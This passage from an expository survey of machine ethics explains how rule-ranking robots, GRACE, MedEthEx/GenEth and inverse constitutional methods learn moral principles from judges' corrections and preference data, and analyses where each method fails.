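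The third encounter has four candidate scenarios. The empty one fails because both rules are triggered and unopposed, so both bind, but the scenario contains neither. The scenario with both rules fails because the robot cannot wait and rescue at once, which makes both rules conflicted. The remaining scenarios are "wait" alone and "rescue" alone. If the robot waits, the rescue rule is conflicted and only the wait rule binds, so "wait" is proper. "Rescue" is proper by the same reasoning. The robot tosses a coin, and the correction then supplies the missing ranking.

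In the fourth encounter, the rescue rule is triggered. It ranks above the wait rule and excludes waiting, so it defeats the wait rule. "Rescue" is now the only proper scenario, and the shield allows only one move.

The robot can learn this ranking only by getting the case wrong. If the coin had come up "rescue" in the third encounter, the judge would have given no feedback, and the robot would have tossed the coin again next time. Half of such robots would still lack the ranking after one hard case, and about one in a thousand after ten. Because each robot that learns the ranking has left somebody in the water at least once, it is better to teach it in simulation.

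### What the update guarantees

According to Dargasz, the update guarantees that the agent's reasoning will agree with the correction in all later situations with the same morally relevant facts. This is true in the bridge example, because the robot will put rescue first whenever B and D hold and the two obligations conflict, wherever the package is going.

With three rules, one correction may not be enough to settle what to do. For example, suppose a robot can do only one of three things: pull out a swimmer, hold a fire door open, or stay with a lost child. It has a rule for each, but the rules are unranked. It holds the door, and the judge says it should have gone to the swimmer. The swimmer rule now outranks the door rule, but the swimmer and child rules are still unranked relative to each other. When the same situation comes up again, staying with the child is still a proper scenario,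 and the robot may pick it.

A later design by Jahn and colleagues, GRACE, closes this gap by ranking the corrected rule above every other rule triggered in the criticised case, whether or not the agent was following it. In the example, one correction would rank the swimmer rule above both the door rule and the child rule. This does not help when obligations are compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose the robot has time for any two of the three tasks, but not all three. Neither of the other tasks alone excludes the rescue, so the rescue rule defeats neither of their rules, however highly it ranks. Following those two rules without rescuing the swimmer therefore remains a proper scenario.

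### A ranking nobody judged

The update also ranks the corrected rule above rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose a robot whose only rule is "if someone is drowning, rescue them" sees a swimmer drowning in a canal. Two equally short routes lead to the water, one along a footpath and one across the grass. The robot takes the footpath and forces a man in a wheelchair to stop. The judge approves of the rescue but says the robot should have kept off the path because somebody was using it.

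The robot adds the rule "if someone is using the path, keep off it". Because it was following the rescue rule at the time, it also ranks the new rule above rescue, although nobody asked it to. The judge correctly saw no conflict between the two obligations, since the robot could have met both by crossing the grass.

The next day somebody else is drowning, the path is in use again, and a fence blocks the grass, so the obligations now conflict. The path rule outranks the rescue rule, so the robot keeps off the path and lets the swimmer drown. The labels are the same on both days, so the robot is acting as guaranteed.

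The judge will object, but the second correction makes matters worse. It ranks rescue above the path rule, but the update only adds rankings, so the path rule also still ranks above rescue. Each rule now defeats the other, which leaves the empty scenario as the only proper one. Its shield allows every move, so the robot is free to ignore both people and deliver its package. A third correction changes nothing, because the robot is no longer following any rule that rescue could be ranked above. Horty's definition forbids circular rankings, and a programmer could add a check for them, but the published steps don't include one. Baum and colleagues do foresee trouble from judges who contradict themselves, but the judge at the canal has been consistent.

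One repair would be to rank the corrected rule above only the rules that conflicted with it in the case at hand, which the robot has to identify anyway. The first correction at the canal would then add the path rule without a ranking. The fenced canal would be a tie, which the judge could settle with one correction. The drawback is that the robot would choose at random in a conflict that the published method resolves, though at the canal that method's answer wasn't based on anyone's judgement. GRACE's broader ranking instead closes the gap with three rules by creating even more rankings that nobody considered.

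The narrower update would still let one correction settle several rankings when it should. Dargasz describes a robot with separate rules for rescuing persons, animals and living beings in general. An animal is drowning nearby and a person is drowning further off. If the judge tells the robot that it should have saved the person, the rule about persons rises above the other two. The narrower update would produce the same result, because the rule about persons clashed with both of the others in that situation.

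### What Dargasz's robot learned

Dargasz tested the prototype in simulated bridge worlds. When the rescue rule binds, the prototype's rescue network takes control. When only the rule against pushing people binds, the delivery network stays in control, and another network, the bridge guard, blocks moves that it predicts will end in a collision.

The main test world was a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crossed the bridge, and any collision there knocked them into the water. Another walked along the southern shore, fell in at a fixed spot, and drowned after 15 time steps unless the robot rescued them. The robot could not see how long a person in the water had left before drowning. Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and the bridge guard on 30,000 random positions. The judge then gave feedback for 100 episodes. It was a program that contained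 both rules and ranked the rescue rule first.

By the end, the robot had the judge's two rules and the judge's ranking. It delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each. Its obligations conflicted 44 times, and each time it pushed the person off the bridge because its ranking put hurrying first. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, it carried out 568 rescues in the 577 episodes that required one. It pushed someone in 40 episodes, the same number that had a conflict.

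The update works as designed, but the problem was very small, with two rules, one ranking, and a judge that already had the answer. Dargasz also trained the networks for rescuing and for guarding the bridge before the robot had either rule. If the judge had introduced a third obligation, the robot could have recorded the rule but would have had no network trained to carry it out. Dargasz proposes that a later version create and train the necessary network when a new kind of obligation arrives.

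### When the rule is right and the act is wrong

Most failures in these experiments were in execution. In a world with two bridges, Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in from the southern shore to one of the bridges. The robot still recognised that it had to rescue them, but its rescue network sent it to the old spot. It carried out a rescue in 99 of the 396 episodes that needed one. Training a new rescue network solved the problem without changing the rules.

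In another world, a person always stood on one of the two bridges. When Dargasz moved that person to the other bridge, the robot knocked them into the water in 438 of 1,000 episodes and never registered a conflict, because the guard network had not learned that the second bridge could be dangerous. Retraining the guard network stopped the collisions, but the delivery network kept trying to use the bridge that was now closed to it, and the robot delivered only 586 of 1,000 packages. The delivery network had to be retrained as well.

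A judge who sees the robot swim in the wrong direction will still tell it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. Under the update of Baum and colleagues, this correction does nothing useful. The robot already has that rule, and step 2 would rank the rule above any others the robot was following and, read literally, above itself. These new rankings would not improve how the robot carries out the rescue. The problem hardly arises in their own design, since they assume that the robot has a correct list of first moves.

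Dargasz's robot ignores a correction if it had already recognised the obligation in question. This protects the rules from spurious changes, but it also means the correction doesn't train the network that failed, because that network learns from a reward that Dargasz wrote by hand.

Some of the corrections the robot ignored were about what a rule means. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone else was on it, but the guard network had learned only to avoid collisions, so the robot would walk up close behind people. When two people were in the water, the judge wanted the robot to start with the one who had fallen in first, but the rescue network had learned to start with the nearest. A human judge could easily have views like these, and the robot would discard them as if they were only about how to carry out a rule. Dargasz suggests also learning the reward from the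 judge's feedback, so that the judge's idea of a rescue shapes the robot's behaviour as well as its reasoning.

GRACE, which Baum and Dargasz helped to design, sends each correction to the part of the system that was at fault. Jahn and colleagues divide the agent into three parts. A *moral module* holds the ranked rules and works out which kinds of act are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which may be a language model or any other AI system, picks a concrete act. A *guard* checks whether that act falls under a permissible kind and blocks it if it doesn't.

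All corrections go first to the moral module, which distinguishes the two faults by whether it had permitted the act that the judge condemns. If it had, its reasoning was wrong and it revises its rules. If it had not, the decision-making module chose badly and the guard failed to stop the act, so the moral module notifies both. The robot that headed for the wrong spot would be an example of the second fault, so its rules would not change. But Jahn and colleagues deliberately leave open how designers build the other two modules, so GRACE has no general method for those modules to learn from the notifications.

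### GRACE's therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with the hypothetical AI therapist that keeps quiet when a patient says they plan to hurt themselves. It starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule outranks the first, so patients can choose to have their own information shared. The rules contain variables, so the same privacy rule covers a name, an address or a diagnosis.

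The patient's first message mentions a park. The moral module detects this location but no explicit wish, so only the privacy rule is triggered, and the only permissible kind of act is to protect the location. The decision-making module cannot send help under that restriction, so it does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing does not disclose the location and allows it.

When the judge objects, the moral module checks its list. It never permitted reporting, so it attributes the error to its own reasoning. It ranks the new rule about reporting foreseeable harm above privacy, the only rule that was triggered. The rule about wishes was not triggered, so its rank relative to the new rule remains undetermined.

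In the second conversation, the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules apply. The assistant has learned that reporting takes priority over privacy, but it has no ranking for the conflict between reporting and following the patient's wish. The moral module therefore permits either, and the decision-making module chooses. Jahn and colleagues suppose that it decides to report and proposes to call a number. The guard may still refuse if this isn't an emergency number.

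The earlier design would settle such a tie with a coin toss. In GRACE, the underlying AI system settles it, and may base its choice on how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. This is surely better than a coin toss, but it leaves the hardest moral choice in the example to the one component whose reasoning nobody can inspect, even though a main purpose of the architecture was to make moral reasoning inspectable.

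Horty's definitions have another odd consequence. Suppose the assistant respects the wish and doesn't report. It could then protect the patient's location too. But the reporting rule is still triggered and still outranks the privacy rule, so it defeats the privacy rule even though the assistant isn't following it. Privacy is therefore missing from the list of permissible acts that Jahn and colleagues derive, and the assistant's rules wouldn't stop it from passing the patient's location to an advertiser.

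The second conversation also shows that, to locate the fault, the moral module has to check whether it permitted what the assistant actually did. Suppose the assistant stays silent and the judge again says that it should have reported. This time the list of permitted acts included both reporting and silence, so the module's reasoning was at fault for permitting silence. If the module checked only whether the list included reporting, it would wrongly attribute the fault to the decision-making module.

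No patient has used this assistant, and the example assumes that the system can recognise an explicit wish or a foreseeable harm in what someone types. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They leave for future work tests of how reliably the full system follows its rules, how much performance it loses by doing so, and whether it can take moral advice from real human overseers.

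The last of these matters most for the update because it demands a lot of the judge. A human overseer would have to notice the breach, name the expected kind of act in the system's terms, and give a reason that matches one of its labels. Dargasz's program always answered in the system's vocabulary, but how often people would do so is unknown.

### Numbers and probabilities

The ranking that the robot learns on the bridge is the same whether the swimmer is about to go under or could float for an hour. Dargasz calls this a critical limitation and compares it to the objection that strict rule-based ethics is fanatical, because someone who will never break a rule may let a catastrophe happen.

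In one series of Dargasz's experiments, the robot started in the hard case 1,000 times. A collision had a 50 percent chance of knocking the person on the bridge into the water, and the swimmer had a 10 percent chance of drowning at each time step. The robot always rushed ahead. It reached the swimmer in time in 761 episodes and pushed the person off the bridge in 456. When the chance of drowning was 30 percent per step, it reached the swimmer in time in only 413 episodes and pushed the person off the bridge in 450.

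We can estimate the effect of a short wait by assuming that the bridge clears in one time step. The wait gives the swimmer one more chance to drown. At a 10 percent chance of drowning, it would prevent about 456 pushes but lose about a tenth of the rescues, or 76. At 30 percent, it would prevent 450 pushes but lose about 124 rescues. Somebody might still prefer to rush, especially if the robot can pull out the people it knocks into the water, but the choice should depend on figures like these, and the robot's ranking cannot reflect them. In the original test world, where drowning took exactly 15 steps, an agent that Dargasz trained on rewards learned to wait one step and saved the swimmer without pushing anybody.

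Dargasz has two replies. The first is that the judge was assumed not to know how long swimmers last or how often collisions push people in, and it is reasonable to put rescue first without that knowledge. The second is that a robot with a fixed ranking never changes its behaviour for a morally trivial reason, whereas one that maximises reward might switch from rushing to waiting when the risk of drowning rises from 10 to 11 percent. The first reply works for a simulation with arbitrary odds. On a real bridge, as Dargasz acknowledges, a swimmer who thrashes about probably has less time than one who is calm, and a judge who can see this should take it into account. The second reply shows that a fixed ranking makes a robot predictable, which has some value, but the robot can still make the wrong choice.

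The same difficulty arises with numbers of people. GRACE's variables let a rule apply separately to each person, so five people on a bridge would trigger the wait rule five times. But the ranking still compares rules one by one. If rescue outranks waiting, the rule to rescue a single swimmer overrides all five instances, and would override any number of them. The decision-making module could weigh the numbers, but only in conflicts that the ranking leaves open. Every correction that settles a conflict therefore also prevents the system from weighing how many people are on each side.

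Dargasz discusses three remedies. One is to let the robot fulfil an obligation well enough instead of perfectly. A move would count as part of a rescue if it kept the rescue's expected success above some threshold. Waiting one step could then satisfy both rules, which would remove the conflict. But the robot's behaviour would depend on a threshold that appears nowhere in the rules it gives as its explanation. Onlookers would see the robot standing still next to a drowning person while its display showed that it was carrying out a rescue.

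Another remedy makes the ranking depend on the situation. In one version of Horty's logic, rules can have rankings as their conclusions. Dargasz uses this version to write two rules. If the robot can avoid pushing anyone and the expected success of the rescue is still above a threshold, not pushing comes first. Otherwise, rescue comes first. These rules make the threshold explicit, so people can debate it.

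The pair of rules needs refinement, though. Suppose expected success is the chance of arriving before the swimmer drowns, and the threshold is 60 percent. If the swimmer is three steps away and has a 10 percent chance of drowning per step, waiting one step leaves a chance of 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the robot sensibly waits. If the swimmer is eight steps away and has a 30 percent chance of drowning per step, waiting leaves a chance of 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. That is below the threshold, so the robot rushes, even though rushing raises the chance only to 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. The robot would risk knocking somebody into the water to improve a nearly hopeless rescue by less than two percentage points. A better rule would depend on how much waiting lowers the chance of success rather than on the chance that remains.

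Whatever form the threshold takes, Dargasz thinks the judge should set it, not the programmer, because it is a moral decision. But the judge in this design can return only an obligation and a reason. The robot can infer from "You should have waited, because there was time" that the threshold was wrong in this case, but not by how much. Dargasz leaves open how to design feedback about the threshold.

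The remaining remedy is to state the obligation more carefully. "Rescue them as fast as possible" conflicts with even the shortest wait, while "Pull them out before they drown" allows waiting if there is time. But a robot that followed only the second rule would never help someone who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. Dargasz therefore suggests keeping both obligations, with preventing a death ranked first, not pushing anyone on the bridge second, and speed third. A judge could teach this ranking with ordinary corrections, and it seems closer to what most people would want from the robot than always putting rescue before waiting. The robot would still have to estimate whether it can arrive in time, and somebody would have to decide how sure it must be before it stops to wait.

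## Inferring a principle from a set of judged cases

The robot on the bridge ranks its reasons without regard to how much is at stake on each side. An older method accounts for these stakes. Ethicists score how far each of two acts satisfies or violates several duties and say which act is better. A program then searches for a general principle that would produce all their verdicts.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed this method in two programs, MedEthEx and GenEth. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that each can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but the Andersons wanted a procedure.

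### Four patients

MedEthEx deals with a single question. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended. Should the doctor accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, trained the program on four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. The doctor should accept.
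- A patient refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A man refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. He is resigned to being an outcast, and the doctor thinks he is depressed. The doctor should try again.

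The ethicist scores both acts from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. The program uses only the better act's scores minus the other's. For the antibiotic, these differences are −4, −4 and +3.

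MedEthEx learned a principle from these four cases that also covers the other 14 cases the scales allow. Under this principle, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

### Raising the minimums

MedEthEx and GenEth both use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. A positive example is a preference the ethicists approve, such as accepting a patient's decision over trying again to change it. Swapping the two acts turns it into a negative example, a preference they reject. A principle is *complete* if it covers every positive example and *consistent* if it covers no negative one.

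The principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for the difference on each duty. One act is preferable to another if the pair meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The search goes like this:

1. Start with a clause whose minimums are so low that every pair meets them.
2. Raise the minimums until no negative example meets them.
3. If this also excludes some positive examples, start a new clause for those.
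4. Stop when every positive example meets some clause.

For example, a care robot might have two duties, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Its patient has told it not to call the nurse. In the first case, the patient is seriously ill, and calling is better. In the second, the patient has a mild headache, and leaving them alone is better. The difference between the two actions on each duty would range from −2 to +2.

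| Pair | Harm avoidance | Autonomy | Should the principle cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| Case two | −1 | +2 | Yes |
| Case one reversed | −2 | +1 | No |
| Case two reversed | +1 | −2 | No |

The first clause starts with both minimums at −2, so it covers all four pairs. The program raises the minimum for harm avoidance. Case two reversed scores +1 there, so the minimum has to reach 2 before the clause excludes both negative examples. By then it has also lost case two, which needs a new clause. This time the program raises the minimum for autonomy, which has to reach 2 because case one reversed scores +1. The result is:

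*An act is preferable if it is at least 2 better on harm avoidance, or at least 2 better on autonomy.*

Neither reversed pair reaches 2 on either duty, so the principle is complete and consistent.

But a different principle fits the same verdicts. If the program had raised both minimums by one step, it would have found a single clause, "at least −1 on harm avoidance and at least −1 on autonomy", which also covers both cases and neither reversal. Anderson and colleagues note that MedEthEx tends to restrict as few duties as possible in each clause. That tendency favours the two-clause version, but it comes from the software, not the ethicists.

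The choice of principle affects how new cases are decided. Suppose calling the nurse is 2 better on harm avoidance and 2 worse on autonomy. Under the two-clause principle, calling and not calling are each preferable to the other. Under the single clause, neither is preferable. Both principles fail even when one act is 1 better on harm avoidance and equal on autonomy. Anyone would choose that act, but neither act is preferable under the two-clause principle, and each is preferable to the other under the single clause. The ethicists would have to judge this easy pair too before the program could get it right.

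### When two verdicts collide

If a third case has the same numbers as case one, but the ethicists say that the robot should leave the patient alone, no principle can fit both judgments. It would have to cover the pair (+2, −1) because of case one and exclude it because of case three. Adding clauses doesn't help, because each clause tests only the two numbers and so treats both cases the same way.

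A principle that fits the judgments exists exactly when no rejected preference scores at least as high as an approved one on every duty. Any clause that covered the approved preference would also cover such a rejected one. When there is no such rejected preference, the program can fit the judgments by giving each approved preference its own clause.

The program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) detects such conflicts, where two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts. The ethicists must then withdraw a verdict or find a difference between the cases, much as a court distinguishes a precedent. They can represent the difference by adding a new feature or widening the scale of an existing one.

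Suppose the patient in case three had signed a refusal of this treatment while in good health. The ethicists add a duty to honour signed refusals, on which the first two cases score 0. In case three, leaving the patient alone scores 2 better on it. The program can now find a principle with three clauses:

- at least 2 better on harm avoidance, and no more than 1 worse on signed refusals;
- at least 2 better on autonomy;
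- at least 1 better on signed refusals.

Calling the nurse in case three is 2 worse on signed refusals, so it no longer meets the first clause.

GenEth starts with no duties and builds its list as ethicists enter cases. One example concerns when a car should take control from its driver. The first case introduced three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and the driver's autonomy. A case about a driver speeding to a hospital added the speed limit and imminent harm to people. Another, with a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, led the ethicist to widen the scales for two features. Building the list this way partly answers the complaint that someone must choose the duties in advance. But if a mistaken verdict contradicts no other verdict, GenEth adds a clause to accommodate it, and an ethicist who wants to keep two contradictory verdicts can always find some difference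 between the cases, whether or not it matters.

GenEth inferred a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. Under one clause, an act is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, whatever else it does. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves, while the automatic control would hold the lane. Taking control satisfies the lane clause, and leaving the driver in control satisfies the clauses about collisions and harm, so under the principle each act is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover every driving situation, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

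### Five ethicists and 28 questions

GenEth learned principles for four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, responding to refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. To test these principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88 percent) matched the program's.

About 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases. A complete and consistent principle necessarily reproduces the verdicts in those cases, so these questions test only whether other ethicists agree with the training verdicts. One of the five ethicists was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

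The program's answer never went against a majority of the five ethicists, which Anderson and Anderson take as a sign of consensus. The consensus looks weaker without the project's ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions must have had two dissenters each. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's ethicist made the majority. Still, no other set of answers could have agreed with these five people more often, because the program's answers always matched the majority's.

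The test can't show whether the program would do well if somebody else described the cases to it. The ethicists read a situation in words, while the program works from scores on a list of duties. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise agreement. It probably would, but it would do this by steering the ethicists towards the program's features, without improving the principle.

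### Weights instead of clauses

It would be simpler to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. The Andersons rejected this, and the four patients show why. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights of preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. The four verdicts require:

- antibiotic: 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*
- virus: 2*a* > 2*g*
- chemotherapy: 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*
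- surgery: 4*g* > 2*a*

The chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* > *a*. The antibiotic case then gives 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative. The virus case requires *a* > *g*, and the surgery case requires 2*g* > *a*. Together, these two give 2*a* > *a*, so *a* must also be positive, which means no weights can satisfy all four cases.

But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2, the antibiotic case would require only 6*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*, and the weights 2, 2 and 3 would fit all four verdicts. MedEthEx's clauses work with either scale, which is an advantage because nobody can say what autonomy score a religious conviction should get.

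*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) proposes a more flexible kind of weighing. Each reason for or against an act has a weight, which other facts can raise, lower or cancel. In the paper's example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2) count for eating it. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) count for giving it to her, and the fact that she stole a toy today (3) counts against. Eating it wins 4 to 2. If your niece regrets the theft, which lowers its weight to 1, and your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, giving her the cake wins 4 to 2.

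A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, estimates the weights from judged cases. It starts with ten sets of weights and counts how many verdicts each set reproduces. It then keeps or recombines the better sets, changes some weights at random and repeats the process for 100 rounds. With 50 relevant considerations, the algorithm learned from 200 cases and found the permissible acts in about 90 percent of 300 new ones. It did no worse when each training verdict had a 40 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. Giving every consideration the same weight found the permissible acts in 62 to 73 percent of cases, so much of the accuracy came from the researchers' specification of which facts bear on which acts.

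All the cases were synthetic, and a weighted model of the same kind had produced the verdicts. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights if morality has this form. A real judge's errors may also all be in the same direction, in which case they would not cancel out as random errors tend to.

Alcaraz and colleagues point out that GenEth needs someone to remove contradictions before it can learn, and that their own system doesn't. Given the two contradictory verdicts about the care robot, their system would get one wrong and keep learning. This is convenient if that verdict was a mistake, but nothing would then have prompted the ethicists to look for the signed refusal.

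### Who supplies the features and the scores

Machine ethics long relied mainly on logic. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a recent turn to reinforcement learning, but some researchers kept working on rule induction. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) replaced the numerical scores with yes-or-no facts for a customer-service chatbot. The trainer first gave the program an answer that claimed, without evidence, that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, and marked it unethical. The program learned from this one example the rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then marked an answer backed by evidence as acceptable, and the program narrowed the rule to answers without evidence. Using yes-or-no facts avoids arguments about scales, but someone still has to supply the facts, as with the labels in the bridge world.

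Language models can now do part of that work. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about acts in 300 ambiguous scenarios. A language model proposed features that might explain the answers, and a simple statistical model learned a weight for each. Together they matched the most common human answer about 60 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for language models asked directly. That baseline is weak, since random guessing would score 33 percent and two of the three models asked directly were small. The features also need checking. In a scenario where a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night, the features included an armed attacker, the late hour and the rural barn. The barn may help predict people's answers, but it is hardly a reason for or against the shooting.

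A language model can also translate a story into duties. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a model to extract 185 dilemmas from classical books and write each one in formal logic as a situation with two competing duties. A separate program confirmed that in 156 of them, either duty could be fulfilled but not both. This check catches faulty logic with little effort, but it doesn't test whether the model described the story fairly.

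In *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes the rules themselves, and a logic program tests them against positive and negative examples. The system solved all 30 standard tasks with each of three models, though none of the tasks involved morality. It still solved them all when the researchers replaced meaningful names with codes such as "p1", but it needed about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many attempts. Hiding the names would also be useful in ethics, because a model given duties called "harm" and "autonomy" may repeat what it learned about them in training instead of inferring a principle from the ethicists' verdicts. On a task without negative examples, one model shortened a correct rule into a wrong one that still passed every test. A moral principle inferred from only four or six judged cases could easily go wrong in the same way.

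Needing only a few cases is still an advantage, because ethicists' time is scarce. The method's other advantage is that people can read the principle it learns. A doctor who doubts MedEthEx's advice can look up the clause behind it and the patient case that produced that clause.

The scores are harder to defend. Under MedEthEx's principle, a doctor may challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous, so the verdict on the man with the growth on his face depends on whether his resignation comes from depression or is his considered view. A doctor who suspects depression would score accepting the refusal at +1 on autonomy and, under the principle, try again to change his mind, while a doctor who thinks the refusal is his considered view would score accepting it at +2 and leave him alone.

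## Turning judgements into written principles

A language model can infer principles without the scores that GenEth needs. It can read descriptions of two options, see which one the judge preferred, and write a principle that would explain the choice. Developers can then infer a constitution, instead of writing one, from much larger collections of verdicts, such as the thousands of comparisons in which people picked the better of two chatbot replies, usually without saying why.

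Most of these comparisons are about helpfulness and style, and few are about right and wrong, so the experiments provide more evidence about the method than about any moral principle.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI goes from principles to judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way. They look for the list of at most *n* principles that maximises

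agreement(people's choices, the choices a language model makes when it follows the list),

where agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two choices match. Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so their algorithm, known as ICAI, takes a shortcut:

1. A language model sees one comparison and the reply that the person chose. It proposes several principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
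2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison. It reports which reply the principle favours, or that the principle is not relevant.
5. The program drops any principle that is relevant to less than 10 percent of the comparisons. It ranks the others by correct predictions minus wrong ones and keeps the top *n*.

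Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons. A principle about detail is relevant to 900 of them and predicts 500 correctly, so it scores 500 − 400 = 100. A principle about politeness is relevant to 150 and predicts 120 correctly, so it scores 120 − 30 = 90. The principle about detail ranks higher, although it is right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the principle about politeness. A principle against helping people hurt themselves might be relevant to 20 comparisons and right in all of them, but the program would drop it before the ranking.

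Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 30 comparisons they had built from arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions it produced often came close to the hidden rules. In a harder test, they took human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed every one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed choices. With a constitution inferred from 65 comparisons, it matched 66 percent of the reversed choices in 65 new comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so how well a constitution works depends partly on the model that applies it.

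Because each principle starts as an explanation of a single comparison, many are too narrow. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found one that favoured replies that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and kept the most central principle in each group instead of a random one. On comparisons where one reply was clearly better, these changes raised accuracy from 71.2 to 73.8 percent. Telling the model each reply's score raised it to 76.8 percent.

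Their results were much weaker on comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach a model to avoid harm. Of the datasets they used, this was the closest to moral judgement. No version scored above 61 percent on it, and an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 57 percent. The inferred principles therefore explained very little about how people had judged harm.

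Even a principle that predicts people's choices well may not be the one they used. Findeis and colleagues found that "choose the overly long reply" correctly predicted about 57 percent of the relevant choices in two large datasets, though probably no one was deliberately looking for excessive length. They stress that the method finds correlations and that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

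### Why a preference needs a reason

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a guess at the reason can go wrong, with an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot replies. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context.

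The raters preferred the second reply, and the reasons they wrote down were about tone. They found the first reply "a little snarky" and thought asking for English was dismissive. But the second reply is also longer and identifies the words that caused the trouble, so a language model might well infer that people want more detail. An agent that had learned to prefer detail would choose a long, snarky reply over a short, friendly one.

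Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), therefore starts from the raters' reasons. A language model rewrites each rater's reasons as general principles, and a program groups similar ones. The model then summarises the five most central principles in each group as one, and the program scores the summaries by how well they predict the raters' choices. The first step involves less guesswork than in ICAI, although the model can still misread a reason. The kidney interviews also showed that people's stated reasons are often incomplete.

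Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, give some evidence of how often the reasons behind people's choices can be found from the choices and replies alone. They trained a small neural network to detect the main differences between two replies, and it found about four per comparison. In 5,000 comparisons where raters had explained their choice, at least one of these differences matched the explanation 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for four features chosen at random from those the network had not detected. The choices and replies clearly contain information about people's reasons, but a method that relies on them alone will often miss the reason a person would give.

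### Which cases people judge

Asking raters for reasons doesn't help with an issue that never comes up. Bell and colleagues searched the raters' reasons in HelpSteer2 for words related to several themes, and found mentions of safety in 2.5 percent of them and fairness in 0.7 percent. In PRISM, where people described how AI should behave before they talked to any models, the same search found mentions of safety in 10.7 percent of the descriptions and fairness in 11.5 percent. Counting keywords is crude, but the gap is large. People care about safety and fairness, but they have little occasion to mention them when they compare two answers to an ordinary question. Developers have also usually trained the models to avoid vile replies, so raters rarely see one to object to.

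Movva and colleagues call a preference *measurable* if the options differ in the relevant respect. Suppose a judge compares hundreds of pairs of rescues by the delivery robot, and in each pair one rescue is faster. The robot can learn from these verdicts that speed matters, but it can't learn whether rescuing somebody matters more than not pushing somebody else off the bridge.

The same problem occurs in real datasets. In both PRISM and a later dataset, Community Alignment, raters were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote all the replies, and they differed more in what they recommended. A constitution inferred from the PRISM conversations would therefore contain more about tone and refusals,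 whatever PRISM's raters thought about other moral questions.

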